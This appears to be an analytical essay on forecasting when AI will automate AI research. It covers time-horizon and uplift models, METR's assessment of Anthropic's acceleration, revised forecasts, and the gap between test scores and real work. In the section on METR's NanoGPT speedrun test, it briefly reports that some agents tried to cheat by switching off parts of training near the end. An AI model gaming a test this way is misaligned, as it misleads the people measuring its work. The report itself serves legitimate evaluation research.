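| Uplift doubles every 7 months | 4.25 | February 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends least on the threshold, which supports using uplift rather than horizons. Changing the threshold from 20 to 32 shifts the forecast by only four months, while the two *AI 2027* forecasters disagreed about the required horizon by a factor of 80.

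Today's uplift is harder to estimate. The figure of 4 is the average in Anthropic's survey of its own staff, and 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study. METR thinks its estimate is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Switching from one figure to the other moves the date by 20 months.

The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, which implies a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. But the first survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean, so the change of method could explain part of the rise. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months partly out of respect for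 colleagues who thought growth was slower.

### The August 2026 forecasts

The three forecasters gave these dates for an Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | Median | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

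All three assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so government limits or voluntary pauses would make the dates later.

In April, Kokotajlo assumed that an Automated Coder would need a one-year horizon at 80 percent. If it needs something like that, it is a harder milestone than a work-year horizon at 50 percent. If the 50 percent horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach a work-year only in spring 2028, several months after his median for the Automated Coder. If that assumption still holds, his forecast requires the doubling time to shorten soon.

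Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date, and he narrowed his range slightly as a result. He also moved his median a month earlier because events had moved at a good part of the pace described in *AI 2027*. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but the methods are not independent, because the same person chose the inputs for each and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. If compute or algorithms improve more slowly than the model projects, all three dates will be too early.

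Lifland and Halstead used the same model but put much more weight on what it might have missed. Lifland moved his dates later in case training data runs short and to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had done with good reason in 2025. Halstead's simulations gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. One of his worries is that companies might not hand over all their coding to technically able systems if their judgement is unreliable or they are poorly aligned.

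The August version also simulates the training run that a company needs before a better algorithm improves its models, which makes the fastest accelerations less likely. Less than three months later, on 10 November, AI Futures Project replaced the August forecasts with an update in which it expected the intelligence explosion in 2027.

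## What has been observed inside AI companies

Every model in which AI speeds up AI research requires an estimate of the current speed-up. People outside the companies cannot observe it, and until November 2026 forecasters relied mostly on staff surveys. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, gave them an outside estimate based on a company's internal records. Five days later, AI Futures Project moved its dates forward, largely because of that assessment.

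### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic refused a few of METR's data requests.

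METR found that progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. At the earlier pace, the past year's gain would have taken almost two years.

Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, contributed to this figure. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

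The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it leaves out some sources of uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted parts of it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show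 other developers how to go faster.

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. The company has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it reported publicly that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

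METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Luisa Rodriguez, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Anthropic has since told investors in its stock-market listing filing that it has crossed the threshold. A company about to sell shares has a reason to make its progress look fast, but in August Anthropic publicly described the acceleration more modestly than METR thought right.

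### What caused the acceleration

METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress. Anthropic's training compute was already growing every year, so only a sharp rise in its growth rate could explain the change. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 ECI points. If Anthropic had been gaining 15 points a year, progress at 1.9 times that pace would require another 13.5 points a year. To get those points from training compute alone, a company that had been expanding its training runs fourfold a year would have to expand them more than thirtyfold a year. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures and would almost certainly have noticed such an increase.

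METR considers AI the main explanation and guesses that its share is about 80 percent, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. Part of the public evidence is testimony from researchers. One told METR that the company was finding promising directions "because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Researchers also reported early signs of Claude doing research by itself in several parts of the training process, though for now AI mostly assists people.

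Rodriguez also cites the timing, because the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence of AI's share a year later. The argument for 80 percent depends more on how long the acceleration has lasted. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but would not obviously have kept it going for a year.

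METR looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months and found no significant limit in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those limits. Forecasters who expect a shortage of experimental compute to slow progress can therefore consider METR's conclusion but can't check the reasoning behind it.

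### Faster progress and more productive workers

On METR's figures, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This multiple is the AI-attributable speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same number in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures forecast of 10 November, and stress that it is a much bigger claim than employees being 1.7 times as productive.

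The difference can be worked out from figures given earlier. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms, in roughly equal parts if Whitfill and colleagues are right. AI assistants help with the algorithms, but they don't make the training runs larger. If training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast to bring overall progress to 1.7 times the old pace:

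$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2.4 = 1.7$$

Greenblatt's formula, in which research labour has an exponent of 0.55, then gives the increase in labour needed if experimental compute stays the same:

$$2.4^{1/0.55} \approx 4.9$$

Researchers would have to be about five times as productive. If they were only 1.7 times as productive, algorithms would improve 34 percent faster and overall progress would be 17 percent faster.

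Anthropic's staff claim a gain of more than fivefold. Applying the same formula to their reports gives the overall speed-up that would follow if they were right.

| Model in use | Self-reported productivity | Implied speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 times (median) | 1.2 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 4 times (geometric mean) | 1.6 times |
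| Claude Mythos 5 (mid-2026) | about 6 times | 1.8 times |
| Best internal model (October 2026) | about 12 times | 2.5 times |

The first two figures come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and the other two from The Indian Express. The October reports imply a larger speed-up than METR measured from all causes together. METR treats these reports as very weak evidence because employees gave them in informal Slack polls, with little effort. Todd also doubts the earlier levels, because a METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

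People's answers also depend on what they are asked. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. Someone who writes three times as many scripts may be adding many of little value. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier overestimates. If other groups exaggerate by a constant proportion, the growth in their answers is still informative, but the answers that rose sixfold between February and October were to different questions and came from different groups of users.

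Productivity can also be estimated from the amount of code people produce, without asking them how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled researcher productivity. The result holds only if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. Even if productivity did double in the spring, that would be compatible with a fivefold gain in October but would not prove it.

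Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which sorts its research tasks by how much of each Claude does. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" under 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

The index can't by itself account for a fivefold gain. If the tasks that Claude leads took up 26 percent of researchers' time, and handing them over freed all of that time, researchers could get about 1.35 times as much done. Most of a fivefold gain would have to come from help with tasks that people lead, which is how the staff METR interviewed described their work. AI could also add to research by trying ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for, which a share of existing tasks would not capture.

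### Readings that give a smaller speed-up

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the AECI scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, after allowing for the size of Claude Mythos's training run. The run was much larger than those of its predecessors, and he says such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part of the analysis Anthropic left visible. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair, but outsiders can't test it.

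METR also gets 1.4 times when it includes models from every developer. One explanation is that Anthropic was behind and has been catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because other companies have already shown what works. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so their scores show less of their ability.

If one company doubles its pace only until it catches up with the leader, the best available horizon still grows at the old rate, which matters a good deal for forecasting it. Public scores gave Rodriguez some reason to doubt that catching up explains the acceleration. She reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to undermine it, and became convinced that the acceleration was real.

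Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. He puts AI's share below half because he counts extra spending on experimental compute as a separate cause. One could also say that AI caused the spending, because the company would have bought fewer machines without AI. Both descriptions may fit the same history, but they lead to different forecasts. If AI makes researchers better but the money for more computers runs out, only the acceleration from better researchers continues.

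The table shows how much the choice of reading matters. Its last column gives the gain in researcher productivity that would produce the speed-up if experimental compute stayed the same.

| Overall acceleration | AI's share of the acceleration | AI-attributable speed-up | Productivity gain required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.7 times | about 5 times |
| 1.9 times | 50% | 1.45 times | 3.2 times |
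| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.4 times | 50% | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |

Even the speed-up in the bottom row would be a real effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The two lower rows are about what he predicted, but the top row is well above it, and Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

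The index may also overstate the speedup, because it consists of tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. But benchmarks can also understate a speedup. METR notes that AI's scores in mathematics have not been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

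METR's horizons do not yet show that progress has doubled in speed. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, the best horizon doubled every 117 days. At 1.9 times that speed it would double every 62 days, but from Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra it doubled about every 97. This does not refute the speedup, because Astra comes from a different company, its horizon of about a work week is a rough second-hand figure, and the three Anthropic models that steepen the AECI line have no published horizons. Astra would have needed a horizon of about 126 hours to match the faster pace, which is probably within the measurement's uncertainty.

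The base-case doubling time of 3.6 months is already based partly on models from 2026, so dividing it by 1.9 would count part of any acceleration twice.

### The forecasts of 10 November

Lifland and colleagues recall that in August Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. With such a system, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028.

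They say METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the set, their model gave a less than 4 percent chance that AI would cause a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. They calculate that such a speed-up puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The new forecast draws on several methods.

| Method | What it does | Superhuman AI Researcher |
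|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends recent progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends staff's self-reported gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growing effect of each added point | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
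| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes that AI can keep accelerating through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The filtered model gives later dates if it must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May, because this requirement rules out many simulations in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

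### Does the revision follow from the evidence?

A forecaster who thought a speed-up of this size was very unlikely, and then read an independent estimate that it had happened, should expect more automation sooner. How much sooner depends on how reliable the estimate is.

Filtering the model on a speed-up of 1.7 treats that number as known. Suppose instead that a forecaster gave a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large. The odds against it would be 24 to 1, so METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely in a world with the speed-up as in one without it to raise the chance to 50 percent. If they were ten times as likely, the chance would be 29 percent. A very high ratio is hard to defend, because METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 times, in which case AI's effect would be much smaller.

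But the 4 percent came from the model, and someone could reasonably have started with 15 percent for a speed-up this large, to allow for mistakes in the model. The same evidence, which multiplies the odds by ten, would bring that person to 64 percent. Either way, the surprise is also evidence against the model, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why it had been wrong. The February 2027 date comes from the simulations that pass the filter, which match one measurement but may do so for the wrong reasons.

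In the median surviving simulation, AI in September 2026 chooses and interprets experiments about as well as a median human researcher. McCandlish's account of METR's findings is more cautious, saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. According to Todd, only one of 18 Anthropic researchers surveyed in the spring thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Models have improved since then, and an AI could judge experiments well without being able to complete them alone, but these observations give the February date little support.

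The research-taste method uses only the recent pace of progress and an estimate of how far AI still has to go, so it does not depend on whether AI caused that pace. If the July and September dates assume progress at 1.9 times the old rate, the remaining distance would take 8 to 10 months from November 2026. At 1.4 times the old rate, it would take 11 to 14 months, with arrival between October 2027 and January 2028. At the old rate, it would take 15 to 19 months and end in the first half of 2028. The measured acceleration therefore moves this forecast by less than a year. The forecast also depends heavily on the estimate of how good AI's research judgement already is, and METR did not publish a measurement of that.

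Agreement among the other methods is weaker evidence than the six rows in the table might suggest, because most of them draw on Anthropic's data, at least two use staff reports, and the automation levels come from ratings by the company's own models. The date projected from those levels also depends heavily on the assumed curve. The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. If it keeps growing in a straight line, it reaches 100 percent in early 2028. On an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it passes 95 percent around March 2027. Even then, Claude would be leading the work under human supervision, which is some way short of a company preferring to have no human researchers.

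The dates are also hard to reconcile with steady growth in the horizon. If the 50 percent horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach about 720 hours in December 2027, or a little over four work-months. Kokotajlo's earlier requirement for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was an 80 percent horizon of a year, so the new forecast depends even more on shorter doubling times than his August one did. A forecaster can accept that dependence or decide that the requirement was too strict, but METR's assessment does not establish which is right.

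A Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is therefore a serious possibility and deserves much more weight than it did in August. It is likely only if AI's research judgement is nearly as good as Lifland and colleagues think, or if the acceleration continues. There is no public evidence for either condition comparable to the 1.9-fold rise in scores.

The proviso about slowdowns could also fail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slower pace, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support him. Lifland and colleagues themselves want an industry-wide pause. Anthropic has reportedly postponed its next large training run until January, which would leave very little time to finish it by February 2027.

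## From test tasks to usable work

The scores in METR's assessment of Anthropic come from tasks that are easy to grade. People at AI companies also give agents ordinary research work, and in 2026 OpenAI and Google began publishing how often the agents finish it. The agents succeed only on much shorter tasks in this work than their test horizons suggest. The first part of the conversion lag is the time between when a system passes tests of a given length and when people can trust it with real work of that length.

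### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an AI classifier to judge from researchers' sessions with coding agents whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would have needed, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

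Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in to steer the agent, and people did so in more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

In the same post, OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a weaker claim than a 50 percent horizon of a few days, because the agents METR tests get no help during a task, and a system that can do some multi-day tasks may still fail at most of them.

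OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to these rates gives a rough time horizon for OpenAI's real work. The fit treats tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoint of each group, and its results are in the last three columns of the table.

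| Month (2026) | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | Fitted 50% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min | 4 |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min | 8 |

Such a curve always fits two points exactly, so the fit doesn't show whether the curve has the right shape. The 80 percent figures also lie far below the shortest tasks used. The 50 percent figure for October is more reliable, because 46 percent is already close to half. That figure is about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

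Success also varies widely with the kind of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others specific tasks, so they overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
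| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

A month-long project usually includes several of these tasks. At these rates, an agent would successfully launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the results 16 percent of the time, assuming that failures at each step are independent. The agent can still be very useful to a person who repairs the failed steps. OpenAI's agents have become good enough at troubleshooting that fewer researchers attend the office hours where teams help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

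Google released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, the model it announced on 30 September. The chart covers only one period, so it shows a level but no trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that some components are becoming automated but people remain involved. Schoon's *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (2026) covers complaints, which Google disputed, that the model did worse in real use than its benchmark scores suggested.

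### Naam's comparison

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. (The fitted curve above gives 16 minutes without any such allowance, so the match is partly luck.)

He compares these figures with the 80 percent horizons that ECI scores imply, assuming 5 points per doubling. The ECI-based estimates are roughly 9 hours, which is 33 times the OpenAI figure, and roughly 6 hours, which is 41 times the Google figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

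The ECI conversion accounts for only a small part of the gap. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, has an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours on METR's chart. That is already 15 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents handled at the same success rate in the autumn.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The fitted curves support this. Between March and October, the 80 percent horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of 19 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every 5 months. If test horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would have tripled at 80 percent over those seven months but grown by only about half at 50 percent.

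The difference arises because the October curve is flatter than the March one. Agents improved a lot on tasks of several hours without becoming much more reliable on short ones. If both curves are given the same slope, as in the version of METR's own fit that predicted best, both of OpenAI's horizons double about every 3.5 months and the gap doesn't widen. Naam's case for a widening gap is therefore much stronger at 80 percent success than at 50.

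### How much of the gap is real

Some tasks that researchers give to agents are impossible as written, which lowers the measured horizon just as broken test tasks do. If one in five of the tasks in OpenAI's October figures were impossible, excluding them would raise the fitted 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes to 44, and the 50 percent horizon from 2.2 hours to 4.1. The larger of these corrections equals about five months of progress at the base-case pace.

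That would explain a good part of the slow growth at 80 percent, since better models still cannot complete impossible tasks. It cannot explain most of a 33-fold gap, and Naam has already made a similar allowance. People who use agents for real work will also keep giving them unclear instructions. A good human researcher would notice and ask for clarification, so some failures on ambiguous tasks are failures of the agent.

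OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If people now give agents harder tasks of the same length, the success rates understate how much the agents have improved. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which is some evidence of this. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of its researchers ran at least four agents at once, which makes it easier to let one try a task it may fail.

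Selection has the opposite effect on the level of the success rate, though. Researchers have little reason to delegate a task they expect the agent to fail, so the rate across all their work is probably lower than the published one. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also inflate the published rate, if agents do worse on work that is hard to check. A cleaner test would have October's models repeat the tasks from March.

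The largest correction accounts for whose time is used to measure a task's length. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, who are new to each project. For repairs to METR's own code, the difference was a factor of 5 to 18. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers working on their own projects, a task it estimates at 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers well over two hours. OpenAI says only that its estimates are for the time a human would take, so the size of this correction is uncertain.

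| How much faster OpenAI's researchers are than METR's testers | Gap that remains | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 33 times | 5.0 | 18 months |
| 5 times | 6.6 times | 2.7 | 10 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 times | 1.7 | 6 months |
| 18 times | 1.8 times | 0.9 | 3 months |

The correction applies to forecasts of when AI can do a month of a new freelancer's work, because the test already measures that kind of month. It doesn't apply to forecasts of when AI can replace a month of an OpenAI researcher's work, since an expert's month contains far more work than a newcomer's. Forecasts of AI-accelerated research mostly concern experts, so most of the gap in those forecasts is a real delay.

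Even a tenfold correction leaves Naam's gap at about three. In a passage of its 2025 study that Witkin quotes, METR suggests several likely causes by listing ways its tasks are easier than real ones. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. Agents don't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, they seldom have to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result.

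### What a gap costs in time

If real work and tests have the same doubling time, the uncorrected 33-fold gap delays every target by 18 months. Google's 41-fold gap would mean a delay of 19 months, and the 18-fold gap at 50 percent success a delay of 15 months.

If real work improves more slowly than test performance, the delay depends on how far away the target is. Let $g$ be today's gap, $N$ the number of doublings the test horizon still needs to reach the target, $D$ the doubling time on tests and $D'$ the doubling time on real work. Then

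$$\text{delay} = D' \log_2 g + (D' - D)\,N$$

The first term is the time real work takes to reach today's test level. The second is the extra time each further doubling takes. The second term is zero when $D'$ equals $D$, but when $D'$ is larger, each doubling of the target adds to the delay, which grows without limit.

The next table uses Naam's figures for OpenAI, with an 80 percent horizon of about 9 hours on tests and 16 minutes on real work. The test horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

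| Doubling time on real work | Delay to a work-month | Delay to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 31 months | 36 months |
| 7 months | 50 months | 62 months |
| 19 months | 13 years | 18 years |

The last row extends the slow growth of the fitted 80 percent horizon, which would put a month of reliable real work in the 2040s. Seven months of data from one company are far too little to support that. OpenAI also changed its method between September and November, so joining the two sets of figures into a longer trend would be risky. But the data are also too sparse to rule out a doubling time of 5 or 7 months, and even that would make the delay two or three times as long as the constant gap implies.

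The delay could also shrink. If companies have trained their models mostly on tasks that a program can grade, and now learn to train them on messier work, the models could improve faster at real work than on tests for a while. Evidence from tasks that people grade gives some idea of how likely this is.

### When people judge the result

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which was relaying a report from MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both skills matter for automating AI research, which involves deciding what to measure and which arguments to believe.

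The models are improving at this work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are not measured in human hours, so they cannot be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. This is some reason to expect slower progress on such tasks than in coding, but the improvement over the past year is evidence against a fixed barrier.

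Even in coding, work that passes the tests may not be usable. The SWE-bench benchmark asks models to fix reported problems in real software projects and checks the fixes with automatic tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, the people who maintain such projects rejected half of the fixes that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. The figure dates from April 2026 at the latest, so the newest models may do better. Maintainers also reject some fixes written by people, so the share of AI fixes rejected for weaknesses specific to AI is smaller than half.

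Rejections on this scale greatly shorten a horizon. If maintainers rejected half of all passing work at every task length, a model that always passed the tests would have its work accepted half the time. At any task length where the model sometimes failed the tests, its acceptance rate would be below 50 percent.

Even a lower rejection rate would shorten the horizon considerably. If maintainers rejected 30 percent of the work that passes the tests, the model would have to pass 71 percent of the time for half its work to be accepted. For a model whose 50 percent horizon is ten times its 80 percent horizon, as in METR's standard fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon for accepted work would be 4.6 times shorter than the horizon for passing tests. At the base-case pace, that is a delay of about eight months.

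But a rejected fix may need only a small correction, in which case the agent has still saved most of the work. Conversely, TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Obvious failures take less effort to deal with than failures somebody has to discover.

### Whether agents save time and money

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure METR has proposed, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement for the same cost. AI agents often make small gains cheaply but fall behind as the budget grows, and above the horizon the human is cheaper. The costs counted are human labour, running the agent and the computing power for experiments.

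METR estimated the human effort behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1 percent of extra speed. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

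The agents started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole project. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that most of them were little more than adjustments to settings. Some agents tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

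The best expenditure horizon, $3,300, pays for 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour. A work-month costs about $25,000 and a work-year $300,000, so the horizon would have to double 2.9 times to reach a work-month and 6.5 times to reach a work-year. That would take about 11 and 23 months if it doubled as fast as METR's time horizon, but no one has yet measured how fast the expenditure horizon grows. METR did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or anything later.

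Twenty-two hours is much closer to the test horizons than to Naam's 16 minutes. A program can measure training speed exactly, and an agent can keep trying until something works. The result therefore supports the view that the gap depends mostly on how easy the work is to check.

The speedrun also leaves out the person who usually decides when to use the agent. Someone who uses it only where it helps should do better than either the agent or they would alone, but METR has found cases in which people with AI did worse than people without it. In its 2025 trial, METR let experienced developers use AI on some tasks but not others. The models of early 2025 slowed them by 19 percent, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, ccm-design-engineer's web summary of METR's work.

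The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, so a system could succeed at hour-long tests and still waste an expert's time. A simple calculation shows how. Delegating a task saves time on average only if

$$p \times T > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent succeeds, $T$ is the time the person would have needed, and $c$ is the time it takes to explain the task and check the result. An expert working on familiar code has a small $T$, so even a modest $c$ can cancel the saving.

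At OpenAI's October success rates, delegating a 3-hour task saves 83 minutes on average, before subtracting the time spent explaining the task and checking the result. Delegating a 6-hour task saves 126 minutes, even though the agent fails more often. Researchers can therefore benefit from giving agents long tasks that usually fail, as long as they can quickly tell whether the agent has succeeded. The delay before agents become useful is much shorter for supervised work than for work that nobody checks, because unchecked work requires an agent that people can trust.

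By 24 February 2026, METR was reporting a speed-up of up to 1.2 times, an estimate it considers too low. The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up is progress, but the best horizon had grown about twelvefold in the same year. Because productivity and horizons are different quantities, there is no reason to expect a twelvefold longer horizon to make people twelve times as fast. METR has also begun to estimate time savings from transcripts of agents' work, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

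OpenAI put the same question to 101 people in its research organisation as a hypothetical trade, asking how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent. If they are right, six people with agents do at least as much as ten without, so each is about 1.7 times as productive. That would speed up overall AI progress by only about a sixth. The researchers attributed most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra to people, and still considered themselves better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue. One pre-training researcher was not at all sure that this would last.

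## From usable work to economic effect

When agents first do a kind of work well enough to be worth using, most firms are not yet using them for it. The second part of the conversion lag is the time from that point to a specified economic effect, such as more output at one firm, higher profits across an industry, or faster national growth. These effects could arrive decades apart.

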